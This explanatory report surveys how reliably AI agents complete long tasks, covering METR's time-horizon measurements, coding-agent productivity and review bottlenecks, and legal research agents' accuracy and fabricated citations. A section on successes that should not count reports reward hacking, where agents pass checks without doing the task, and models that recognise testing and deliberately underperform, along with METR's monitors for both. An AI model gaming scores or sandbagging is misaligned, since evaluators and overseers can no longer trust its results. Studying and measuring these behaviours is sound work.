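METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), a post that accompanied the original paper, observed that agents often seemed to struggle more with stringing actions together than with any single step. Long tasks are difficult even for an agent that is good at every step, because each step is another chance to fail. Suppose a task takes 100 steps, any mistake ruins it, and the agent gets each step right 99% of the time. Its chance of finishing is 0.99^100, or about 37%. At 99.9% per step, the chance is about 90%.

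By the same calculation, an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time has an even chance of finishing a task of 69 steps. At 99.9%, the task can be 693 steps long. Cutting the error rate to a tenth makes the feasible task ten times longer, so a small improvement in accuracy can greatly extend the time horizon. This matters for a coding agent that makes several hundred tool calls before it replies.

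The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a version of this model for METR's data in 2025. It replaces steps with time. An agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, counted in minutes of human work, just as a radioactive atom has the same chance of decaying in each minute. Statisticians call this a constant hazard. If H is the half-life, the chance of completing a task of length t is

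S(t) = 2^(−t/H)

H is also the 50% horizon, and it determines the horizon for every other success rate. An agent with a half-life of 12 hours, roughly the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, has an 80% horizon of 12 × log₂(1/0.8), or about 3.9 hours. Its 90% horizon is about 1.8 hours, and its 99% horizon is about 10 minutes. Someone who wants the agent to fail only once in a hundred tasks would have to give it tasks about one-seventieth as long as its 50% horizon.

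For short tasks, METR's logistic curve gives similar results to the constant-hazard model. With h at 12 hours and β at 1, the 80% horizon is 3 hours and the 99% horizon is about 7 minutes. The two models' predictions differ more for tasks much longer than h. On a 48-hour task, the constant-hazard model predicts a 6% chance of success, while the logistic curve predicts 20%. Results on very long tasks would help to decide between the models, but METR has fewer of these tasks than of any other length.

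In both the step-by-step arithmetic and Ord's model, a mistake is final, but agents often recover from mistakes, as the billing agent did when it undid its first edit. If an agent makes an error on 1% of its steps but repairs nine out of ten before they do any harm, only 0.1% of its steps make the task fail, and its chance of finishing 100 steps rises from 37% to 90%. Repair at a steady rate fits Ord's model, since it only makes the half-life longer.

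The model becomes inaccurate when the chance of repair changes during the task. If an agent can run a full test suite at the end, it may lose only time from a mistake in the first hour. Most of the danger then comes from errors the tests can't detect and actions the agent can't undo, such as emailing a customer. Long tasks can also get riskier over time, because the context fills up and compaction may drop an instruction. A coding job with good tests should therefore have a lower hazard near the start than the model predicts, while a long research job with no way to check intermediate results might have a higher one near the end.

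### Running the same task again

An agent with a 50% success rate might succeed at each task half the time, or it might always succeed at half of the tasks and always fail at the rest. METR reports that on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and sometimes succeeded at the rest. These task lengths are close to GPT-5's horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, as measured on METR's earlier suite.

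These results are hard to reconcile with a constant hazard that is the same for every task. With a half-life of 2 hours 17 minutes, even a 90-minute task would have only a 63% chance of success on each run, and would succeed six times out of six about 6% of the time. GPT-5 was far more consistent than that. Ord's half-life may describe the average over many tasks fairly well, but it can be badly wrong for a particular task. If a model lacks one necessary skill, or repeats the same misunderstanding on every attempt, it would fail every time, whatever the task's length.

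The difference matters to anyone who plans to run an agent more than once. Developers use *pass@k* for the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and *pass^k* for the chance that all of them do. Suppose GPT-5 succeeds half the time on the tasks where its results vary. Across the whole set of tasks, it would then have a 66% chance of succeeding at least once in six attempts and a 34% chance of succeeding all six times. If every attempt at every task were an independent coin flip, the figures would be 98% and less than 2%.

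An agent like this repeats the kinds of work it can do more dependably than its average score suggests. Retrying a failed job helps less than one would expect, because a third of the jobs will fail however often the agent tries them. Pass^k is the better measure for a company that wants the same report every Monday, and pass@k for a mathematician who needs one proof and has a program to check it.

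### Successes that should not count

Any of these rates can be too high if an agent gets a passing score without doing the task, which is called reward hacking. METR looks for it by searching its records for keywords, having language models read them, and checking them by hand. Several people then review the suspicious runs and decide on any change to the scores. Some of the tasks METR removed or rewrote for the 2026 suite had been easy to exploit this way.

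Undetected cheating can lower an agent's true horizon by a larger fraction than the share of successes that were cheats. Suppose an agent has a measured horizon of 12 hours and β equal to 1, and one in ten of its apparent successes, at every task length, was a cheat that nobody caught. Its true horizon would be 9.6 hours, a fifth lower. The problem is probably worse on long tasks, where an honest solution is harder to find and a reviewer has more to read.

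An agent can also deliberately score below its ability. The *Progress Report* mentions that models are typically aware when someone is testing them, and that capable ones may underperform on purpose. METR has improved the automated monitors it uses to catch cheating and deliberate underperformance.

### Benchmark tasks and ordinary work

METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and results that a program can score. Most jobs involve other people, missing information and unwritten standards, and METR acknowledges that its tasks are much "cleaner" than real work. It found that agents did worse on its messier tasks, and that their performance dropped substantially when METR judged the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic scores.

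Internal figures from OpenAI give some idea of the size of the gap. The company published *Research acceleration* (2026) in November, and *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. By either formula above, an agent with a horizon of one working week on METR's tasks should complete a three-hour task more than 90% of the time. OpenAI's agents succeeded on 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference, the process of running a finished model.

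Some of that difference comes from how people count hours. A task that takes three hours for someone who knows OpenAI's code might take a METR contractor much longer. The agents in OpenAI's figures may also have been weaker than its best current model. Even so, Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that OpenAI itself says its models do worse on tasks from its employees than on METR's original suite.

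The commentator and investor Ramez Naam argues that the tasks agents can reliably finish in real work are far shorter than METR's chart suggests, and that the gap is growing. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses internal data from OpenAI and Google to estimate how long a real task can be if an agent is to succeed 80% of the time. Faisal reports the estimates as about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. The horizons extrapolated from METR's chart are 33 and 41 times longer, respectively.

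Naam's ratios are less certain than they look. He estimated the METR side of the comparison by converting a general capability score into an equivalent time horizon, not by measuring the same agents. The 80% horizon is also very sensitive to tasks that no agent could do, such as those with a missing file or an impossible request. Naam answers an objection about such tasks in an addendum, but their effect can be large. For example, an agent with a constant hazard of failure and a 12-hour half-life has an 80% horizon of 3.9 hours. If 15% of its tasks are impossible, the horizon falls to about one hour, and if 19% are, it falls to 13 minutes, even though the agent's skill hasn't changed. An 80% horizon of a few minutes is therefore a good reason to be wary of leaving an agent unsupervised, but weak evidence about how fast agents are improving.

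The clearest shortfall is in work that calls for judgement. For its November update, METR had models design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. They have improved somewhat at evaluation design, where METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" and models a year earlier "clearly below the bar". *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports a similar result for work at Epoch AI, another research group, where none of six models met the standard the group expects of an employee.

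Training probably explains much of this. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answer and reinforcement learning works well. It cautions that progress on other kinds of work may not have sped up in the same way. METR has only a few judgement tasks so far, and Matt Putz, one of the researchers behind the update, expects trends on such work to remain hard to establish.

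## Agents in software development

Software development suits agents better than most office work because a program can check much of the result. Code is also text, which a model can read and write directly. Programmers keep it under version control, which records every change, so they can usually undo a bad edit easily, but version control won't restore a customer database that an agent deletes. The first users of coding agents were also programmers, who could read and judge the output.

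In the first half of 2026, METR found that agents inside AI companies finish projects that would take experts days or weeks when progress is easy to verify, such as finding security holes and making programs faster. In MirrorCode, a benchmark by METR and Epoch AI, an agent has to recreate a complex program in another programming language without seeing its source code. Current agents can do this for programs that would take a person weeks, and they can check their copy against the original. A developer deciding how much a billing program should charge a customer who cancels halfway through a month has no such reference.

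### From an issue to a merged change

Work on a shared codebase often starts with an *issue*, a written report of a fault or request for a feature. A developer can now assign an issue to an agent, which works on a copy of the code and then opens a *pull request*. This is a proposed change that others can inspect before anyone merges it into the main version. For the billing program, the issue might read "customers who join in February pay too little". The pull request would contain the corrected daily price, the new test for March and a short explanation.

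The project's automated tests then run on the proposed version, and another agent may review it. At Anthropic, an automated Claude reviewer looks for bugs and security flaws before a change can merge, according to *When AI builds itself*. Osmani's *Agentic Code Review* cites GitHub's report that more than one in five reviews on its platform involves an agent. A human reviewer usually makes the final decision to accept the change, ask for revisions or reject it.

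Developers can do other things while the agent works. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) describes a senior Microsoft engineer whose coding assignments often need five to ten clarifying prompts, each followed by a wait of 10 to 15 minutes. The engineer spends that time in meetings or reviewing other people's code. Another keeps several jobs going at once, such as documentation, prototypes and tools for the team.

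### How much code AI writes

Figures for AI-written code are hard to compare because companies count different things. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. Anthropic's leaders have said 90% or more, but that figure includes scripts and experimental code that never reach the main codebase. When its chief executive, Dario Amodei, made a similar claim earlier, Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* estimated that a minority of teams had reached 90% and that the average for merged lines was more like 50%.

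Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in April 2026 that AI generated 75% of the company's new code, up from 25% in 2024 and 50% the previous autumn, according to Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company's new code is AI-generated* (2026). Fortune (2026) reports that one OpenAI researcher no longer writes any code by hand, but gives no company-wide figure.

*Octoverse* (2026), the annual report of the code-sharing site GitHub, gives the broadest figures on the use of coding agents, which Rojas (2026) summarises in *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests*. In September, an agent wrote the first draft of more than 40% of pull requests on the site, up from 17% in March. AI World's *AI agents are increasingly writing open source software code* (2026) found a much lower share in a million open-source projects. Nobody has measured the share across the whole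 industry, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026).

| Source | Share | Date | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | over 80% | May 2026 | Lines merged into Anthropic's codebase that it can attribute to Claude |
| Semafor, EconoTimes | 75% | April 2026 | New code at Google that AI generated and engineers approved |
| GitHub | over 40% | September 2026 | Pull requests whose first draft came from an agent GitHub could detect |
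| AI World | 10% | May 2026 | Pull requests that list an agent as co-author, in a million open-source projects |

GitHub describes its figure as a minimum, and its data suggest that it misses some agents. GitHub counted 110 million pull requests opened by agents in September, about six times as many as in March. Combined with the two percentages, these counts imply that pull requests without a detected agent also rose, from roughly 90 million to as many as 165 million. People may have been busier, but undetected agents probably account for part of the increase.

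None of these figures measures productivity, because an agent can write a lot of code that nobody needs. Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but says this almost certainly overstates the real productivity gain.

### Trials of developers' speed

Researchers don't agree on how to measure a developer's productivity. In *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, Wittig and Mailach (2026) found 187 different measures across the studies they reviewed, with a single study typically using five. According to *Vibe Coding* (2026), the most repeated result, a 55% speed-up with GitHub Copilot, comes from an experiment by GitHub's own researchers in which 95 developers built one small web server. *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026) describes a later randomised trial with 4,867 developers that found an average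 gain of 26%, concentrated among juniors.

In the first half of 2025, METR studied 16 experienced open-source developers working on 246 tasks they chose from their own projects, which they knew well. METR decided at random whether they could use AI for each task. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. Dubach notes that the developers nevertheless believed AI had made them 20% faster.

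The tools in that trial are long out of date, but the developers' misjudgement is still a reason to distrust self-reported gains. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI. When asked how much AI had raised the value of their work, METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they had the earlier result in mind.

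METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025, with ten of the original developers, 47 new ones and more than 800 tasks. With AI, tasks took 18% less time for the returning developers and 4% less for the new ones. Both confidence intervals ranged from a clear speed-up to a 9% slowdown. In February 2026 METR said that the data were an unreliable guide to the current effect of AI, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without it. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of the participants said they had held back tasks that they did not want to do by hand. One participant finished none of the tasks that METR had assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged some developers from taking part.

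A trial can miss most of the time AI saves if developers withhold tasks from it. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take two hours by hand, and AI would save 5% of the time on seven of them and 90% on the other three. AI would cut the total from 20 hours to about 14, a saving of 30%. If the developer withholds the three tasks where AI helps most, the trial will measure a saving of only 5%.

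Agents also made it harder to measure how long a task takes, because a developer may work on something else while the agent runs.

METR considers its estimates a likely lower bound. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the data and found a speed-up of 6% overall and 12% on tasks where the developers had expected AI to save substantial time. The tasks that developers withheld would therefore probably have raised the average, but the reanalysis can't show by how much, because developers were most likely to withhold those with the largest expected savings. METR is considering shorter trials with higher pay. It could also assign each developer to work entirely with or entirely without AI, but it would then be even harder to find people willing to work without it.

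### Pull requests and finished work

Studies of company records avoid some of these problems because nobody has to give up AI. Murphy-Hill and colleagues studied engineers at Microsoft, their employer, after it began to roll out Claude Code and GitHub's Copilot CLI widely in January 2026. For engineers who used either tool in the first full week of January, they estimated how many pull requests the group would have merged without the tools, based on colleagues who used neither. Adopters merged about 24% more than this estimate over the following 16 weeks (interval 14.5% to 33.7%). All of the engineers already had AI in their code editors, so the increase is the extra benefit of the command-line agents.

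Adoption was voluntary, so the adopters might have been about to have a productive few months anyway. The researchers repeated the calculation as if the rollout had happened in October 2025 and found no effect, which is some evidence against this. They also found that the same engineer merged 15% more pull requests in weeks with three days of agent use than in weeks with none, and 50% more in weeks with five or more days. This is weaker evidence, because engineers may use agents most in weeks when they have many easy changes to make.

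Agents may also change which work gets done. One Microsoft engineer used an agent to split a huge test project into five files, a job the engineer would never have taken on otherwise. Epoch AI found that, on a small but growing share of days, one contributor to OpenAI's public Codex repository produced work that would have taken an experienced developer more than 24 hours without AI. AI models estimated those hours, so they are less reliable than a count of pull requests.

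Coding agents may increase the amount of code firms write without increasing the amount of software they finish. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) followed 718 firms from January 2021 to March 2026 through an analytics platform that records both coding activity and completed work, and compared early adopters of agents with firms that adopted them later or not at all. After adoption, firms produced 30% more lines of code and 23% more pull requests, but the number of issues they resolved showed no statistically significant change. An issue is resolved only once the code is in use. The data rule out a rise of more than 12% in resolved issues. Chen and Stratton found no sign that issues had become larger, which would have hidden a real gain.

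Their pull-request figure is almost the same as Microsoft's, so the two studies support each other up to the point where code goes to review. It is unclear whether newer models have closed the gap since March. A better score may not be enough, judging by the result stated in the title of *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026).

### Passing the tests and being fit to merge

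Benchmarks can make agents look more useful than they are because they usually don't include code review. SWE-bench Verified, a standard coding benchmark, gives a model an open-source codebase and a real bug report, and counts the repair as correct if it passes the project's tests. METR (2026) asked four maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, who decide what goes into those projects, to review 296 AI-written changes from the benchmark, nearly all of which had passed. The changes came from five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. METR did not tell the maintainers whether a person or an AI had written each change.

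Maintainers don't always agree with one another, or with their own past decisions, so METR also gave them 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged. They accepted only 68%. METR scored the models relative to that figure, so a model with 34% of its changes accepted would get 50%. After this adjustment, the maintainers would still have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests. On the adjusted scale, the models scored 24 percentage points lower with maintainers than with the automatic tests.

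Some of the rejected changes did not fix the reported fault, and some broke other parts of the program. Others worked but were too long or ignored the project's conventions. Tests can't detect that last kind of problem, because they check only what the code does. In the billing program, an agent might write a new function to count the days in a month when the program already has one. All the tests would pass, but if somebody later corrected one function and forgot the other, customers could see different charges on different screens. A maintainer would probably ask for a revision to prevent that.

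The Qwen Team found that tests can also reject good solutions. According to OpenAI, one reason is that programmers often write tests to confirm one particular change. METR looked for wrongly rejected fixes in 27 issues and found them in one.

The result doesn't mean that agents can't write code that maintainers would accept. Each model had one attempt and no feedback, while a human contributor would normally revise a rejected change and try again. METR thinks that better instructions could solve many of the problems. The tasks were also small, as the human fixes averaged about 17 lines, and the newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5. Many Anthropic employees thought Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 but about as good by May 2026. AI World found that maintainers of open-source projects were rejecting a smaller share of agents' contributions than before. The rejection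 rate is therefore probably lower now, although neither comparison is as careful as METR's.

### When code arrives faster than people can read it

Chen and Stratton attribute the missing output mostly to review. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer and drew more comments, and reviewers sent back a larger share of changes for revision. Anthropic also reports that human review has become a bottleneck and relates this to Amdahl's law, a rule from computing under which the steps that haven't sped up limit the speed of the whole process. For example, if a change takes ten days from request to release, including four days of writing code and two of review, an agent that writes ten times as fast cuts the total to 6.4 days. If review then takes twice as long, the total rises to 8.4 days.

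A backlog can also keep growing. A team that can review 50 pull requests a week can keep up with 45. If agents raise that 45 by 23%, as in the firms Chen and Stratton studied, about 55 arrive each week and the queue grows by about five a week.

Reviewers can try to keep up with coding agents by reading less carefully. According to Fortune, Boris Cherny, an engineer at Anthropic, reported merging or submitting 22 pull requests one day and 27 the day before, all written by Claude. In an eight-hour day, 27 pull requests leave less than 18 minutes for each, including time spent directing the agents. According to Rojas, 87% of changes that start with an agent affect several files, compared with 79% of other changes. *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) found that coding agents improved productivity but harmed understanding, so the person who assigned the work may not be able to explain it to the reviewer.

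It is harder to tell how many more defects reach users. CircleCI, a company that runs automated tests for software teams, analysed 28 million runs. According to O'Reilly, activity rose by 59%, but the median team got 7% fewer changes into its main branch, and the share of successful builds fell to 70.8%, a five-year low. The data cover only one vendor's customers, and a failed build is a fault that was caught, so the figures show more rework but do not show that users received worse software.

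Security flaws are a particular worry because code that contains them often passes every test. The billing program could calculate every charge correctly and still let a customer open someone else's invoice by changing a number in the web address. Unless somebody has written a test for that, a reviewer has to notice it. Counts of merged pull requests and resolved issues don't measure such flaws, which may stay hidden for years. Agents are also very good at finding flaws in existing code, which gives maintainers more to fix. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities in important software within weeks, and that fixing them quickly enough is now harder than finding them.

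Automated review is the obvious way to reduce the load on human reviewers. When Anthropic tested its reviewer on past changes, the tool would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai. That is useful, since human engineers had missed all of those bugs, but the other two-thirds would still have gone through. A reviewing agent may also miss the same errors as the agent that wrote the code, especially if both use the same model. If both misread an issue in the same way, the review adds little protection.

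## Agents in legal research

Legal research means finding the statutes, regulations and court decisions (called authorities) that govern a question, and working out how they apply to a client. Agents can search and read this material easily because nearly all of it is text. But one missing or outdated authority can reverse the answer without making the agent's memo any less convincing, and lawyers have no equivalent of the tests a programmer can run on an agent's code.

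### From a client's question to a memo

*Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on questions from practising US attorneys. In one question, a Virginia haulage company chooses two refrigerated trailers from a manufacturer. A finance company buys the trailers and leases them to the haulier under a contract that makes the payments "absolute and unconditional". Four months later the refrigeration fails, and the manufacturer goes bankrupt without honouring its warranty. The haulier has stopped paying, and its lawyer needs to know whether it may do so and whether the finance company is responsible for the trailers.

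An agent might work through the question like this:

1. It splits the question into issues: what kind of lease this is, whether the payment clause holds when the goods are defective, and who gave a warranty.
2. It searches Virginia's statutes and case law for each issue.
3. It reads the promising results and learns that the state's commercial code has special rules for a "finance lease", in which the lessor mainly provides the money.
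4. It searches again with that term and finds the section that makes a business's payments irrevocable once it has accepted the goods.
5. It follows citations back to earlier decisions, and looks for later ones that may have overruled them.
6. It drafts a memo with a source for each point. The haulier has to keep paying, and its warranty claim is against the bankrupt manufacturer.

For the fifth step, lawyers normally use a citator, a database that lists every later decision citing a case and flags those that criticise or overrule it. The agents in this benchmark had web search, a free case-law database called CourtListener, and tools for reading and storing documents, but no citator.

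Claude Opus 4.8 made 38 tool calls on the trailer question and cited eight real authorities, but left out one of the 12 elements that a correct answer needed. Kimi K2.6 made 174 calls and included all 12 elements, but cited nothing. Grok 4.3 never opened the case-law database.

In a basic search-and-answer query, software retrieves passages once and a model writes an answer from them. If the section that decides the case uses the term "finance lease" but the client's question doesn't, the search may miss it. An agent can search again with a term it learned during the research. Some experimental agents also check their work as they go. *LawThinker* (2026) verifies each step for accuracy, relevance and correct procedure, and reports an 11% gain over fixed workflows on simulated court tasks.

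Several commercial products now work this way or are moving toward it. AI Legal Directory lists Thomson Reuters's CoCounsel, which has an agentic mode called Deep Research and links its answers to primary sources. LexisNexis's Lexis+ AI checks citations with the company's own citator, Shepard's. Vincent, which the software company Clio now sells, draws on more than 850 million court records worldwide. Clio's *Is AI Accurate Enough for Legal Work?* states that students using Vincent in a trial produced no more hallucinations, or false statements presented as fact, than students working without AI. Many lawyers also use general products such as ChatGPT, which can search the web but not the subscription databases.

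### Four kinds of error

Software can check for some errors in a memo much more easily than others. The first two examples in the table come from real court filings collected in *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026).

| Error | Example | What software can check | What a lawyer has to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented case | "Graham v. Nyquist (1974)", which does not exist | Whether a case with that name and citation exists | Very little, if the database is complete |
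| Real case that does not support the claim | A Pennsylvania defamation decision, cited for a point it never discusses | Whether a quotation appears in the text | Whether the court's reasoning supports the point |
| Overruled authority | *Chevron v. NRDC* (1984), which the US Supreme Court overruled in 2024 | Whether a citator lists a later decision against it | Whether the part the memo relies on still stands |
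| Missed authority | A memo on the trailers that never mentions the finance-lease rules | Almost nothing | Whether the search was wide enough |

Models can help with the second kind of error, but not yet dependably. In *Is this Citation on Point?*, Verma (2026) altered genuine citations from court opinions and legal briefs and tested whether models could detect the changes. Models caught 93% to 100% of the citations that substituted an unrelated case. When Verma changed only the page number within the same case, they caught 37% to 61% of the errors in court opinions and 52% to 83% in briefs. They tended to accept a page on the right topic even if it did not support the claim. The models that caught more errors often raised more false alarms. GPT-4o caught the most wrong pages in court opinions, but it also rejected about a third of the valid citations.

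Liu and colleagues ran a similar test with agents on 1,300 excerpts into which they had inserted errors. Their best agent, built on GPT-5, found 84% of the false citations. Its combined score for thoroughness and precision implies that about six in ten of its warnings were false alarms. About a quarter of all citations in this test were false. A typical brief should contain far fewer, so an even larger share of the warnings would be wrong.

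A missed authority is the hardest error to detect because the memo contains no citation to look up. A program can detect the omission only if someone already knows the right answer, as the attorneys who write benchmark questions do.

### What tests of legal AI have found

In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) ran the first systematic test of commercial legal research tools. They put over 200 queries to products from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, and to GPT-4, and checked the answers by hand. The commercial tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of queries, although some makers had advertised them as free of hallucinations. In an earlier study, according to Stanford HAI, general chatbots hallucinated on 58% to 82% of queries. All of those products are now out of date.

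In October 2025, *VLAIR*, a report by the model-testing company Vals AI, compared three legal AI products and ChatGPT with lawyers on 200 US legal research questions. A law firm supplied the lawyers, who could use any research tool except generative AI. Other lawyers and law librarians graded the answers without knowing who or what had written them. Accuracy counted for 50% of the score, source quality for 40% and presentation for 10%. The four AI products scored between 74% and 78%, and the lawyers scored 69%.

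The lawyers still did better on four of the ten types of question, mainly where context and judgement mattered. They tended to write shorter answers, which may have lowered their marks for completeness. Selection favoured the products, because vendors could withdraw before publication, and the vendors that had signed up for an earlier version of the comparison chose not to take part. Each question was a single prompt with no follow-up, so the comparison is better evidence about answering questions than about agents doing long research.

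The best evidence on how AI changes people's work comes from a randomised trial. In *AI-Powered Lawyering*, Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues (2026) gave law students six realistic assignments, such as writing a client email or a legal memo. Each of the 127 students did two assignments without AI, two with an early version of Vincent, and two with o1-preview, an OpenAI reasoning model (Needham, 2025). The work was better with AI on four of the six assignments. Students finished five of the six faster, saving 14% to 37% of the time with Vincent and 12% to 28% with o1-preview (LawNext, 2025).

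The published version of the trial reports productivity gains of 50% to 130% on five of the assignments. A 37% time saving alone would raise output per hour by only 59%, so the larger gains must also reflect better work. Accuracy results were mixed. The graders found 11 hallucinations in work done with o1-preview and three in work done with Vincent. vLex, which made Vincent at the time, claimed in *Ready for Primetime* (2025) that Vincent's count was lower than that of students working unaided, while Needham describes the two counts as about the same. The counts are too small for the difference to mean much.

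Unlike those two studies, *Legal Research Bench* tested the agents of 2026, with 413 questions and 13 models. Fifteen attorneys, with an average of 15 years' experience, wrote and reviewed the questions and listed the items a correct answer had to contain, an average of about nine per question. An answer passed only if it included every item and all its citations were genuine. The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, passed 42.9% of the time but only 8.7% without tools, so most of its success came from finding and reading authorities. A model graded the answers and agreed with a panel of attorneys about as often as the attorneys agreed with one another.

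Claude Opus 4.8 earned 85% of the available marks on average, about twice its pass rate, because many of its answers were nearly right but still failed. Across all 13 models, the average pass rate was 44% in health law but only 15% in family law. It was also lower on questions that required reconciling several authorities, so lawyers have some idea of which memos to distrust most.

Agents that did more research did not reliably perform better. Kimi K2.6 passed 15.5% of the time despite averaging 112 tool calls per question, compared with 29 for Claude Opus 4.8. About 41% of failed answers missed an item central to the legal conclusion, and 4.3% of all answers had the right content but failed because of a bad citation.

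Newer models do better. On 5 November, Gemini 4 Carbon led the live leaderboard for Vals AI's *Legal Research Bench* (2026) with 55.8%, against 43.8% for Claude Opus 4.8. The leaderboard uses 208 of the questions, so the three models tied for second place, at 55.3%, were one question behind. Price had little to do with the result. Of the models tied for second, Muse Spark 1.3 Max cost 59 cents and took about five minutes per question, while Claude Fable 5.1 cost $23 and took almost an hour.

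Agents pass less often when they have to produce finished legal documents. Harvey, a legal AI company, has a benchmark in which an agent drafts documents, spreadsheets or presentations from a set of files. In May, Harvey reported that the best model completed 7.1% of the tasks with nothing missing. Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026) reported a best score of 27.1% as of 19 November. Some of that rise may come from repairs to the test, which had included 17 requirements no agent could meet. The leading model, Gemini 4 Argon, met 96% of the individual requirements, so someone who could find the mistakes in a typical draft would need to make only a few corrections.

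Neither benchmark includes a score for lawyers, so it is unclear how far a pass rate of 56% falls short of ordinary professional work, which also has omissions. But that rate is clearly too low for a lawyer to file an agent's research without reading it.

### Fabricated citations in court

In the first well-known case, *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), two New York lawyers filed a brief that cited six court decisions ChatGPT had invented, and stood by them after the other side could not find them. The judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000.

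Courts have since dealt with many more. The researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a worldwide database of decisions in which a court found, or implied, that a party had relied on hallucinated material. It listed 206 cases in July 2025 (MPR News, 2025) and 2,184 by 10 October 2026, including 1,492 in the United States (Vaquill, 2026). Charlotin explains in *AI Hallucination Cases* that most entries involve fake citations, but some involve other kinds of false material. The database omits fabrications that nobody noticed, and part of the growth may come from judges and opponents checking more carefully.

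Many of these cases involve general chatbots rather than legal research agents, and many of the filers had no lawyer, so the count doesn't measure how often agents invent cases. But legal research systems can also hallucinate. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* cites *United States v. Farris*, a 2026 federal appeals court decision, as an example.

Newer models still fabricate citations. Liu and colleagues asked eight successive default models in ChatGPT to draft the kinds of document that had got people into trouble, and checked over 8,000 citations. The share of fabricated citations fell from around 25% with GPT-3.5 to 1.2% with a mid-2024 version of GPT-4o, then rose to 6.6% with GPT-5.1. Newer models also cited more cases per document, and more obscure ones, which take longer to check.

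Penalties have become more severe. On 24 November 2026, the Supreme Court of Ohio indefinitely suspended a Cleveland attorney who had been dishonest about citing four AI-invented cases in a lawsuit against the city (Court News Ohio, *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations*, 2026). The suspension was also for neglecting clients and making other false statements to courts.

### The lawyer's duty to check

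A lawyer remains responsible for a filing whatever software helped to write it. In the United States, professional rules require lawyers to be competent and truthful with the court. *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (2026) emphasises that lawyers cannot pass these duties on to a tool. In July 2024, the American Bar Association applied the rules to generative AI in Formal Opinion 512. Lawyers may use it, but they must understand its limits and review its output, and the amount of checking depends on the tool and the task.

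In June 2025, after a barrister cited five cases that did not exist, the High Court in England similarly said in *Ayinde v Haringey* that lawyers who use AI for research must check the results against authoritative sources before relying on them. The court referred the lawyers involved to their regulators and warned that serious breaches could amount to contempt of court. It also expected heads of chambers and managing partners to take practical steps to make sure their colleagues comply.

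These rules leave lawyers to decide how much checking is enough, with little evidence to help them. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) notes that existing studies are few and measure different things, while the products change quickly. A firm that wants to know how often its research agent misses a controlling case in family law will probably have to run its own tests.

### Whether checking cancels the saving

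In *The Verification-Value Paradox*, Yuvaraj (2025) argues that lawyers gain much less from AI than its promoters claim, because they have to check everything it produces. In an article for the University of Auckland, Yuvaraj hypothesizes that any gain in efficiency brings correspondingly more verification work. Slaw's *GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox* (2025) objects that the argument rests on no new empirical evidence.

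The trials suggest that the hypothesis is too broad. The students in Schwarcz and colleagues' study saved time even though they had to hand in finished work. But they did not face a judge who might sanction them, and some hallucinations got through, so a practising lawyer would need to spend longer checking. *Parthenon Law* (2026) estimates that its system drafts legal documents about 70 times faster than a lawyer, but this excludes the time the lawyer spends reviewing the draft.

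*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) reports a trial that is harder to reconcile with the hypothesis. People reviewing default judgments, which courts issue when a defendant doesn't respond, were faster and more accurate with an AI tool. The tool gave highlights and citations that led them to the relevant text. The paper also describes an earlier experiment by Nielsen and colleagues, in which 206 law students read legal complaints. AI highlighting cut their time by 30% with no measured loss of quality, but AI summaries alone saved no time. A highlighted passage is quick to check, while checking a summary may mean reading the whole document.

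How long it takes to check an agent's research depends mostly on which error the lawyer is worried about. Suppose the trailer question would take four hours by hand, and an agent produces a memo with nine citations. If reading each cited passage and confirming that it is still good law takes ten minutes, the lawyer can check all nine in an hour and a half and save more than half the time. But to rule out a missed authority, the lawyer has to search independently, which could take most of the original four hours. Yuvaraj's hypothesis is most plausible in that case. Even so, few lawyers repeat a colleague's entire search before relying on it, and an agent that misses no more than the colleague would still save time under the same standard.

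AI can also make good work worse. Minnesota Law's *Research Insights* describes a trial in which about 100 law students all used AI to revise a memo in the final stage. Weak drafts often improved, but some of the strong ones deteriorated.

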